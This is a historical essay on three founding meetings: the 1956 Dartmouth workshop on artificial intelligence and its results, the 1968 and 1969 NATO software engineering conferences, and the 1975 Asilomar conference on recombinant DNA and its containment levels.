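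Cyberneticians took part despite McCarthy's new name for the field. Ross Ashby, Julian Bigelow, Warren McCulloch and Shannon had all been to Macy conferences. On 23 July Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself at random whenever it became unstable, until it found a stable arrangement. Solomonoff noted that it had no memory, so if it learned to handle situation A and then situation B, going back to A took as long as the first time. Trenchard More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit has an even chance of settling on any trial, and all of them must settle at once, four units will take about 16 trials on average and twenty will take about a million.

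Ashby and McCarthy agreed that day that the real difficulty was search, meaning finding a good arrangement among an enormous number of bad ones. This was probably the closest the summer came to a shared problem, but it did not become a shared project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about working together on chess. Bigelow could tolerate it, and Oliver Selfridge and Rochester would go along without enthusiasm. Shannon liked chess but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence. Arthur Samuel, who was writing a program to play checkers, thought checkers would do just as well. Minsky was "very much against" chess and wanted more people to take up his own idea, a program for geometry. The group dropped the chess proposal with ten days of the summer project left.

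McCarthy later gave several reasons why nobody worked together. In 1987 he said that the money came through in December, when most people already had summer plans, and that they should have waited until 1957. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a 2006 note, he mentions the reduced grant but says the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". Lack of money is a poor explanation, since he had also said in 1987 that he didn't think they spent all of the $7,500. The chess discussion fits his main reason better, because at least seven people were in the room and free to start something, but most of them preferred something else.

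### What came out of it

The organisers promised a report to a mailing list of 47 people but never wrote one. McCarthy thought that people already working on AI mostly carried on as before, and that people working on other things did not switch to AI. He could name two direct scientific results, and each began with a participant's idea that someone else took from the workshop.

Minsky's geometry program was one of them. A program that looks for a proof by working backwards from a theorem can generate a great many intermediate statements, most of them false. Minsky suggested giving the program a diagram and having it drop any statement that was false in the diagram. Suppose the program is trying to prove two angles equal by showing that they belong to congruent triangles. If the triangles plainly have different shapes in the diagram, it can skip trying to prove them congruent. Rochester liked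 this idea and gave the project to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who joined IBM that September. Gelernter, who had not been at Dartmouth, had a working geometry prover by 1959.

The other result was the programming language Lisp. Newell and Simon described how they stored logical formulas as lists, in which each item includes the address of the next, so that a formula can grow or shrink while the program runs. McCarthy loved the lists but disliked the language they had written for handling them. He advised Gelernter to add list operations to Fortran, IBM's new language for scientific calculation. Gelernter's group did, but their version did not allow recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. With recursion, a programmer can define the length of a list as zero if the list is empty, and otherwise as one more than the length of the list without its first item. McCarthy wanted to write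 programs that way, and in the autumn of 1958 he started Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades.

He also thought of alpha-beta pruning while Alex Bernstein of IBM was presenting an unfinished chess program, but Bernstein was unconvinced. If a program has already found a move that guarantees a draw, and the first reply it examines to another move wins for the opponent, it can reject that move without examining any other replies. The technique later became standard in chess programs.

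Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He had written and copied a paper, met some interesting people, and "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". Trenchard More was much more positive, and listed ten or so people who had influenced him. But the summer helped Solomonoff more than his notes suggest. He had asked McCarthy how to predict the next symbol in a long sequence that describes events in the world. McCarthy came back the next day and suggested that if Solomonoff were wandering through an old house and found a computer printing out his sequence, he would bet that the computer's next symbol would be correct.

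Solomonoff eventually turned this into a general theory of prediction, published in 1964. To predict a sequence, he considers every program that would print what has appeared so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The prediction is the weighted average of what all these programs predict. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever print anything, but the theory gave later researchers a precise version of the idea that simpler explanations deserve more trust.

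Minsky credited Solomonoff's Dartmouth paper, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), with turning him from neural networks to programs that manipulate symbols, saying that Solomonoff's ideas "completely replaced my older approach". He wrote this more than fifty years later in memory of a lifelong friend, so he may have exaggerated. If he is even partly right, McCarthy was wrong to think that everyone carried on as before.

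### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon stayed only briefly, but McCarthy called them "the stars of the show". With Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in propositional logic. They took the theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

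Theorem 2.01 in that book is a good small example. It says that if a statement implies its own falsehood, then it is false:

(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*

Here → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". One of the axioms is (*p* ∨ *p*) → *p*, where ∨ means "or". Replacing *p* with ¬*p* gives (¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*. Whitehead and Russell define *a* → *b* as ¬*a* ∨ *b*, so ¬*p* ∨ ¬*p* is the same as *p* → ¬*p*. This gives (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*, which completes the proof.

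The Logic Theorist had to find such steps itself, starting from the theorem to be proved. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would match the goal after substitutions like these. If nothing matched, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B in which B matched the goal, and then tried to prove A. To prove *a* → *c*, it could also take a known theorem *a* → *b* and try to prove *b* → *c*. Each new goal might lead to several others, so the search formed a branching tree.

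A program that tries every branch of such a tree soon has too many to search. If there are ten options at each step and a proof takes five steps, there are 100,000 sequences to try. If rules of thumb cut the ten options to two, there are only 32. Newell and Simon called these rules heuristics. The Logic Theorist, for instance, checked whether two formulas looked roughly alike before trying to match them in detail. But a heuristic can discard the one branch that contains the proof. RAND's *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report on the program, contrasts this approach with the systematic methods that programmers ordinarily used, and compares it with how people solve problems.

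Newell and Simon first worked through the program by hand, and Shaw later ran it on RAND's computer. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85.

This made it much closer to one of Kuhn's exemplars than anything in the proposal. Anyone could check the proofs, and could learn the technique without caring about logic, because chess and geometry also involve searching a tree too big to search completely. Students could also study the code, because *The Logic Theory Machine* (Stefferud, 1963) included a detailed listing of a version rewritten for teaching. Minsky later said he had taken Newell and Simon's program rather casually because he had already sketched the same kind of search for geometry and worked it through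 by hand in about an hour.

A successful exemplar can also mislead people about how widely its method applies. *Conjoined Twins*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the Logic Theorist as the first of several famous demonstrations that stayed in textbooks for generations although their techniques worked only in very specific situations. Newell and Simon tried to extend the Logic Theorist's techniques in a sequel, the General Problem Solver, with disappointing results. Later theorem provers were much better, but they used other techniques, and their makers did not claim to imitate human thought.

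### From a summer to laboratories

In September 1956 the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE) held a symposium on information theory. McCarthy meant to present several papers from the summer there but missed a deadline. Only a paper on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and others on simulated nerve cells got into the proceedings. McCarthy also gave a talk summing up the summer, and thought the symposium had drawn engineers' attention to the subject.

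In the spring of 1958 McCarthy and Minsky, who were both moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Jerome Wiesner, the head of its electronics laboratory, that they wanted to start an AI group. McCarthy recalled Wiesner's enthusiasm and believed that without Dartmouth they would have met "a blank stare". By 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where he set up another AI project. Newell and Simon already had a base at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and helped to create its computer science department in 1965. These three places became the main American centres for AI, and they trained doctoral students, which the Macy group could never do.

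Industry was less reliable. IBM had employed Rochester, Samuel, Bernstein and Gelernter, but according to McCarthy it was against AI from 1959 until about 1983. The largest funding came instead from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department created in 1958. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who had talked to the Macy group about distorted speech, took charge of its new computing programme in 1962. From 1963 ARPA funded Project MAC at MIT, which included Minsky's group, and it also supported the work at Stanford and Carnegie. Penn cites a report that less than ten years after Dartmouth the MIT group had an annual budget in the millions of dollars, more than 130 times the Rockefeller grant.

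The workshop probably deserves little credit for this. Licklider wanted people to work with computers interactively, instead of handing in a stack of cards and waiting for the results. McCarthy was an early advocate of time-sharing, which lets many people use one expensive computer at once. Haigh points out that AI researchers needed the biggest machines available and cared about running code, which fitted well with the development of interactive computing. ARPA would have had reasons to fund that development even without the workshop.

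The name "artificial intelligence" took longer to gain acceptance. Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing", and that phrase appears in the title of an August 1958 RAND report listed by Bitsavers, an archive of old computer documents. McCarthy wrote that Newell and Simon kept using it for some years, until most people accepted that the field's name should state its long-term goal. By 1965, McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, were using the new name in a funding request, *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*.

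In 1966, ten years after the workshop, AI had a common name, three strong university groups, doctoral students and a generous funder. Its main international conference began in 1969 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1970. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. By 1976 the field looked permanent, even though broken promises had made governments reluctant to keep paying for some of its best-known projects.

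### What happened to the seven topics

The proposal was a poor guide to what researchers did next. In 1963 Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, a collection that many teachers used in place of a textbook. Haigh lists its main subjects as game playing, theorem proving, answering questions in ordinary language, recognising patterns, learning and decision making. Game playing and theorem proving, in which early AI had its best-known successes, are not among the proposal's seven topics. In his part of the proposal, Shannon suggested that the group start with much simpler tasks and work up to chess and theorems.

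Language became a large area of research. Part of the topic of abstractions did too, as knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts so that a program can reason with them. Researchers made much less progress on getting a machine to form its own abstractions from raw data. Work on programming for AI produced Lisp and helped produce time-sharing, and most of it soon became part of computing in general.

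The size of a calculation also became a major subject, but outside AI. The four organisers had called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid, and had asked how to avoid trying every answer. Theoretical computer scientists took up very similar questions in the 1960s and 1970s and built computational complexity theory. Its most famous open question, P versus NP, is whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly too.

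Neuron nets fared worst among the topics that already had a following. Researchers cited work on them widely until the early 1960s, but much less than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s. Minsky helped cause this decline with *Perceptrons* (1969), a book he wrote with Seymour Papert on the limits of a simple kind of network. Nearly all of today's AI systems are neural networks, so this topic eventually mattered more than any other on the 1955 list, but the leading AI laboratories largely ignored it for decades.

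Randomness attracted little more interest. Solomonoff was the only person at Dartmouth who focused entirely on probability, and McCarthy thought that probabilistic methods would produce far too many possibilities to search. AI researchers tended to look down on probability for a long time afterwards, though statistical methods later took over language processing. Samuel's checkers program improved itself until it played better than he did, but hardly anyone built programs that improved themselves more generally.

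Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, credits Dartmouth with separating AI from related efforts and defining its main areas of focus. Her first claim is better supported than her second, because the programs that people had got working shaped those areas at least as much as Dartmouth did.

### Founding event or myth

Grace Solomonoff, citing the historian Ronald Kline, quotes a description of the workshop as "a piece of AI mythology". According to Penn's summary, Kline argues that the foundation halved the money, participants dropped out or left after a day, and the research lacked a common direction. All of this is true, but a disorganised meeting can still have important consequences. The dates are a bigger problem for the founding story.

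Newell was writing about a chess-playing machine in December 1954, and he and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist a year later. *Allen Newell*, a tribute published by the National Academies, says that people usually think of this program as the birth of AI. RAND issued the report describing it on 15 June 1956, about three days before the workshop began. The field's first exemplar therefore did not depend on the workshop, and Newell and Simon would have had their salaries, computer and university without it.

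The workshop did not create much of a network either. McCarthy and Minsky had spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories. Minsky and Ray Solomonoff were already friends. McCarthy had visited Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh and talked about their theorem-proving program before they agreed to come, so he might well have learned about list processing without the workshop.

But the meeting did change some people's work. Rochester went back to IBM with Minsky's geometry idea and put Gelernter on it, so an outsider was soon working on a problem from the meeting. McCarthy and Solomonoff both took up ideas they had heard there, and Minsky says he changed his whole approach. Wiesner's welcome is weaker evidence, because it rests on McCarthy's memory and because by 1958 the Logic Theorist and better computers had given Wiesner other reasons to be interested.

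McCarthy thought that the main result was "the concept of artificial intelligence as a branch of science". He had already used the name in the proposal ten months before the workshop, but the workshop and the symposium in September helped to spread it. Other names were also in use, and the 1958 symposium at the National Physical Laboratory was on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". If McCarthy had never organised the workshop, a field much like AI would very probably have grown up around Newell and Simon's work, though it might now be called complex information processing.

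## The NATO software engineering conferences, 1968 and 1969

Software engineering barely existed when organisers chose it as the title of a conference, as with artificial intelligence at Dartmouth. The Science Committee of NATO, the Western military alliance, sponsored two conferences on it, at Garmisch in Bavaria in October 1968 and near Rome in October 1969. Each lasted five days and had about fifty to sixty participants, many of whom went to both. Many who were at Garmisch later called it one of the most stimulating conferences of their lives, but Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, called Rome "a five-day torture".

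### Garmisch

Brian Randell, an IBM researcher who co-edited the reports on both conferences, recalled in *The 1968/69 NATO Software Engineering Reports* (1996) that the title "software engineering" probably came from Friedrich Bauer, the Munich professor who chaired the first one. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) explains that the title was deliberately provocative because it implied that software makers needed the kind of theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that older branches of engineering already had.

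At the time, "software" mostly meant the programs that make a computer usable, such as operating systems and compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions. Manufacturers usually supplied this software free with the machine. The most notorious example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new range of computers. Edward David of Bell Laboratories told the conference that, by IBM's account, it had taken over $50 million a year and at least 5,000 person-years of work.

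Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, sorted the participants by employer. Twenty-four came from universities, ten from corporate research laboratories, ten from other parts of computer manufacturers, five from software and service companies, and three from government. More than half had contributed to Algol, a programming language that an international committee had been developing since 1958. Bauer was one of Algol's founders, and several others were quarreling bitterly over its latest version. Nobody came from a bank, an insurance company or any other ordinary business that employed programmers. The participants discussed OS/360 more than any other software, but Haigh found none who had worked on it, except on one of its programming languages.

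Participants disagreed about how serious the problems with software were. John Buxton, a British professor, said that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well. An IBM employee complained of the "aura of gloom" and said that the OS/360 users he knew seemed reasonably satisfied. Another participant disliked the word "crisis" because nobody had much trouble writing a payroll program. Douglas Ross of MIT answered that healthy arms and legs are no help to someone having a heart attack. The main worry was very large systems, such as air traffic control, in which a failure could kill people.

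David and Cambridge University's Alexander Fraser blamed the habit of doing research, development and production in a single project. A company would promise a delivery date for something nobody yet knew how to build. David said estimates were often accurate to within 10 to 30 per cent when a task resembled earlier ones. One consultant said that after 18 years in the business he would like, just once, to do the same thing again.

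J. A. Harr of Bell Laboratories presented some of the few measurements, which came from four programs for an electronic telephone exchange. Teams of 83 and 60 programmers produced 515 and 630 words of finished program per person-year, while teams of 9 and 13 produced about 2,230 and 2,270. The large teams were writing a different kind of program, to run and maintain the exchange, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the roughly fourfold difference came from team size.

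The organisers had drawn up a long list of topics under the headings of design, production and service. They included how to organise a large group of programmers, how to measure what each one produces, and who is responsible for finding errors after delivery. Any company with a big programming project already had these problems, so newcomers could work on them without first accepting a particular theory. The participants agreed on very few answers. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Laboratories wanted an industry that would sell standard software components, like the standard parts other engineers buy, but Ross warned that there was "no worse word than 'breakthrough'" in discussing solutions.

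### How the report was made

Note-takers wrote down where each remark came on the tape. After the conference, Randell and his co-editor, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, spent a week in Munich looking for the best remarks and had only those transcribed. For one of Dijkstra's remarks, all three note-takers together had written only dashes and a question mark. On the tape, he said that if manufacturers seriously offered the impossible things users asked for, the whole business was "based on one big fraud".

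The participants had agreed on an outline for the report before they left, so the editors arranged the quotations by subject. Remarks from different days, and from papers written months earlier, therefore read like one conversation. Naur wanted to print only quotations, but Randell persuaded him to add short introductions and links. The editors named the speakers and left disagreements unresolved. NATO distributed free copies from January 1969. McIlroy called the report "a triumph of misapplied quotation". Alan Perlis, who had given the keynote speech, handed it out to his graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University and told them it would change their lives.

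The phrase "software crisis" appears once in the Garmisch report, in a linking passage by the editors, who attribute it to "some members", although historians often write that the participants declared such a crisis. Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, traces the phrase's later popularity to Dijkstra, who used it four times in his 1972 Turing Award lecture. Dijkstra claimed that it had been blasphemy to talk of such a crisis before Garmisch, but a trade magazine had listed late and failed software projects as early as 1961.

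Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers cleverly combined a greatly exaggerated crisis with clear recipes for solving it. The claim of exaggeration is somewhat plausible, because many participants said that most software worked. There is less evidence of clear recipes, since the speakers at Garmisch mostly recommended patience and small steps.

### Rome

The organisers planned the Rome conference as a direct sequel that would cover techniques in detail and leave out most of the discussion of management. The mix of employers hardly changed, with 26 people from universities, 12 from corporate research laboratories, 11 from other divisions of manufacturers and 7 from software and service companies. But in *Software Engineering Techniques*, Buxton and Randell (1970) thought the main result was discovering a "communication gap" between theorists and people who ran large projects.

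An argument over specifications shows what went wrong. Seegmüller, a participant, proposed twelve steps for designing a system. The designers would list everything it should do, describe an imaginary machine that did those things, and make the description mathematically precise. They would then divide the machine into modules and simulate them, going back a step whenever the result was unsatisfactory. Another participant replied that this method worked for small systems, which did not need it, but hardly ever for large ones. A member of the OS/360 team said that they had been extending their system since 1966 and that its requirements were open-ended by definition, so they could never have started from a complete specification. People had criticised OS/360 at length at Garmisch, but nobody there had been in a position to give that answer.

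On the last day, the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey tried to reconcile the practitioners and the theorists. He had heard that the practitioners felt they had been invited "like a lot of monkeys" for the theorists to look at, and that the theorists felt nobody would let them speak. He used recursion as an example of the gap between theory and practice. Everyone who wrote programs alone knew how much it helped, he said, but almost no large project used it. A university could not afford a 500-person-year project to prove the point, and no manager would change such a project on an academic's word. He proposed a "pilot plant", a medium-sized system that manufacturers and researchers would build together.

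Someone asked how big a pilot project would have to be, and another participant called out "Multics!", an operating system that universities and companies were already struggling to build together. David doubted that any demonstration could be a properly controlled experiment and wanted to collect data from real projects instead. Randell thought a pilot project would never convince people who did not want to be convinced.

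People at Garmisch had seen large projects run late, so they could agree that it happened. To agree on techniques, they would have needed evidence that a particular technique made large projects cheaper or more reliable, and David told the Rome conference that there was a "profound lack" of such evidence.

The organisers also wanted NATO to pay for an International Software Engineering Institute. Randell calls this a "hidden agenda", but the Garmisch report mentions that the Science Committee had considered an international institute of computer science in 1967. The sessions on the proposal were meant to show wide support but drew a lot of scepticism. Tom Simpson of IBM wrote a satire called "Masterpiece Engineering", in which a conference in the year 1500 sets up an institute to speed up the production of great art. The institute measures its painters by brush strokes per day and puts Leonardo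 da Vinci in charge of buying canvases.

According to Randell's *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (2018), all this killed the idea of an institute "stone dead". NATO never held a third conference. The editors wanted to print the satire as the last chapter of the conference report, but the organisers talked them out of it. The report also leaves out the sessions on the institute, so the story of its failure rests largely on the memory of Randell, who disliked the whole conference.

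### The field grows up without its founders

Garmisch changed what some participants worked on. Dijkstra was already developing structured programming, in which a programmer builds everything from sequences, choices and loops, each with one entry and one exit, so that a reader can reason about one piece at a time. He was depressed in 1968, and later named the conference as one of two things that helped him recover and write his main work on the subject. Randell instead asked how people could rely on programs that still had bugs. At Newcastle University he helped to develop the recovery block, in which a program checks its own result and, if the check fails, returns to an earlier state and tries a different method.

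Several participants in the Algol quarrel, including Dijkstra, Randell and Naur, then joined an invitation-only working group on programming methodology, which first met in July 1969. The group usually kept no minutes and had no official product. Haigh thinks it served the purpose of the NATO conferences better than they had. Its members did much of the early work on proving programs correct.

Meanwhile other people took up the name "software engineering", and twenty years after Garmisch it looked like a lasting field. Randell thought many of these people had little right to the name, and for about ten years he refused to use it or go to any event that did. The International Conference on Software Engineering began in 1975, as *Information Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) records, and so did the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. By 1979, when Randell relented and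 spoke at the fourth of these conferences, a few American universities had begun master's degrees. In 1984, fifteen years after the scheme for a NATO institute collapsed, the US Department of Defense set up the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The department depended on large and expensive software, which probably gave it a stronger reason to pay than NATO's scientists had.

By then its researchers were studying cost estimation, testing, project management and ways of measuring quality, and Dijkstra's mathematical approach had become a minority interest. Haigh says most of these subjects were missing or marginal at Garmisch. This is a slight overstatement, because the organisers' list included schedules, costs, quality control and the measurement of programmers' output.

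### Is it engineering?

The argument over the word "engineering" began at Garmisch. Perlis asked whether software engineering differed from computer science or systems engineering. Ross was sure it was engineering, because its main purpose was "to do something for somebody". Dijkstra preferred the Dutch title "mathematical engineer", and Randell wanted a broader name, such as "data systems engineering".

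One standard definition of software engineering, quoted in *Information Systems and Software Engineering*, is the application of a "systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach" to developing, operating and maintaining software. By this definition, anyone who works methodically enough is an engineer. David Parnas, who had worked on software design since the 1960s, disagreed in a 2011 article quoted by Randell. He wrote that most people called software engineers were really "Paid Software Developers", because they had no credentials relevant to the job. According to The Register's *Cold War comfort on software engineering's birthday* (2008), there was still no formal qualification forty years after the 1968 conference. American licensing boards introduced an examination in 2013, but so few people took it that the boards dropped it in 2019.

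The dispute concerns verification as well as credentials. A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load before building it. Programmers mostly find out whether a program works by testing it, and tests cover very little. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, which is why Dijkstra thought programming had to become a branch of mathematics. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and the practitioners at Rome had said they could rarely write down in advance what a large system should do.

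Randell thinks the answer depends on the kind of software. Packages that thousands of people buy have improved enormously, because they start simple, compete, and get better with each version. Large systems built for one customer still fail in the ways people described at Garmisch. His example is a project to computerise patient records and other services for England's National Health Service. The government effectively abandoned the project in 2011, after it had met very few of its goals. Software engineering has lasted for decades as a field, although it has not reliably solved the problem that brought its founders together and its researchers have not agreed on whether its name is accurate. Kuhn's exception for technology fits the field well, since people who need large programs will pay for research on them even if the researchers share no theory.

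### A name or a market

It is unclear whether naming a widely shared problem was enough to found the field. The participants at Garmisch agreed on no techniques, and those at Rome tried to and failed, but a field still grew up under the name used at Garmisch, software engineering. Mary Shaw, one of the students to whom Perlis gave the report, became a leading academic champion of software engineering. But the name spread slowly. Haigh searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, and found only 11 publications up to January 1971 that mentioned both NATO and software engineering, and 12 more from 1972. In a 728-page volume based on a 2001 conference, pioneers of the field mentioned Algol on 64 pages but hardly mentioned the NATO conference.

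Commercial demand better explains the field's growth. One speaker at Garmisch said that Europe had about 10,000 computers and that the number was rising by 25 to 50 per cent a year. Another estimated that a European manufacturer with fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 probably had 1,000 to 2,000 ten years later. In 1969 IBM began to charge separately for software, which helped create an industry that sold it. Fred Brooks, who had managed OS/360, was not at Garmisch, but in 1975 he published *The Mythical Man-Month*, perhaps the most widely read book on software engineering. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025) also describes the field as built around problems of industrial scale. Companies and governments would have wanted help with these problems even if NATO had not held a conference.

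Demand does not explain the shape the field took, however. Managers of business computing also had plenty of late and disappointing projects in 1968, and most had never heard of the NATO conferences. Many of their problems came to be studied in a separate field, information systems, which developed largely in business schools. Some research on such problems was very likely to appear, but it could have been divided between fields differently. The Garmisch guest list included two dozen academics but nobody who ran an ordinary company's computers, which probably helped make software engineering a branch of computer science.

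## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for joining DNA from different species. The software engineers at Rome could not agree on techniques in five days, but the biologists already had their technique and a thriving field in which to use it. They had to decide whether to resume experiments that biologists had voluntarily stopped the year before.

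### Cutting and joining DNA

DNA has two strands made of four chemical units, A, C, G and T, with A always opposite T and C opposite G. Bacteria make restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences. A doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one of them, EcoRI, in 1972. EcoRI cuts the two strands of the sequence GAATTC a few units apart, leaving each new end with a single-stranded tail, AATT. Any two of these tails can pair up, even if one came from a bacterium and the other from a toad, and another enzyme can then seal the join.

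To copy a foreign gene, a researcher cuts it out with EcoRI and uses the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. When the researcher mixes the two, some pieces join into larger rings, and some bacteria take these up and copy them every time they divide. At one division every twenty minutes, a bacterium can have a billion descendants in about ten hours, nearly all with the new gene. Biologists call this cloning a gene. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford University did it in 1973 with plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They and others soon added genes from an unrelated bacterium and then from a toad, as Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes*.

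The alarm began in 1971 over a planned experiment. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, intended to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would also multiply inside bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and some early batches of polio vaccine had contained it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Mertz described the plan at a workshop that June, and that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The bacterium they would use, *Escherichia coli*, also lives in the human gut, and Pollack worried that it might carry tumour genes into laboratory workers. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed putting the virus's DNA into bacteria.

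### From a phone call to a pause

Berg also organised an earlier, less famous meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973. About 100 scientists reviewed the viruses that laboratories were using and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in people. One participant said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the research led to control of cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that those who died might have no connection to the research.

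In June 1973, Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire what the enzyme EcoRI could do, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs for a discussion of the dangers. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the final morning, and the participants still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned the Academy that biologists might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and suggested it set up a committee.

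The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Cohen found out afterwards that nobody who worked on plasmids had been there and threatened to write his own letter, so Berg asked him to sign the committee's. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

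The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. There were few laboratories to persuade, and the pause was expected to be temporary.

### Three and a half days

The Academy sponsored the conference, and the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Berg decided the final guest list. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg and colleagues, gives the attendance as 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The reporters had agreed to publish nothing until the conference was over. On the first morning, David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told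 the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The organisers had asked three working groups to bring draft rules. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses produced a long, cautious document that sorted experiments into many classes. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such rules. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood its instructions and wrote its report after dinner on the night before the conference. It proposed using the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented because he wanted to wait for safer organisms.

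On the second afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on biological containment. The idea was to breed bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. It was not entirely new, but it gave people who disagreed about the danger something to work on together. Several specialists in the virus lambda stayed up that night and had designed a safer version by morning. The animal-virus group then revised its report to recommend both physical and biological containment, and this time Lewis signed too.

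On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke. One of the four non-scientists at the conference recalled, in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to explain how severely society would punish scientists if a dangerous organism escaped. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts decide negligence and strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they weren't careless. He added that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the scientists' laboratories. According to Fredrickson, the scientists became more determined to finish the work themselves.

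The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and put it to the participants on the last morning. Brenner proposed a vote on one sentence, that the work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over", and almost everyone agreed. The details were much harder to agree on. People tried to change the definitions of hazards from the floor, and one man complained that the others had "prostituted" his working group's statement. Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement as the lunch bell rang. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he hadn't seen the final wording.

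The participants agreed less than the near-unanimous vote suggests. Anderson told Fredrickson fifteen years later that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The deadline and the lawyers' warnings probably contributed as much to the result as the scientific arguments did. NIH had already set up the advisory committee that Berg's group had asked for. The committee first met the day after the vote and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

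### Matching containment to risk

The organisers' final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, came out in June 1975. It rests on two principles. Researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers defined four levels:

| Level | Kind of experiment | Laboratory | Bacteria and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the DNA) |
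|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | New organisms that seem no more harmful than the old ones | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Ordinary until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate | Might produce something that causes disease or disturbs an ecosystem | Gloves, more use of safety cabinets, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside |
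| High | Possible harm is severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Weakened and rigorously tested |

Suppose a researcher in 1975 wanted to find a particular human gene by cutting up all the DNA in a human cell and cloning the pieces. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at a specific six-unit sequence, which turns up by chance about once in 4,096 (4⁶) units. Human DNA is about three billion units long, so EcoRI would produce roughly 700,000 pieces, and the researcher would have little idea what was on any of them. The organisers thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was especially likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so they required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria and vectors. The same experiment with frog DNA could be done in a low-risk laboratory with the safest bacteria and vectors available.

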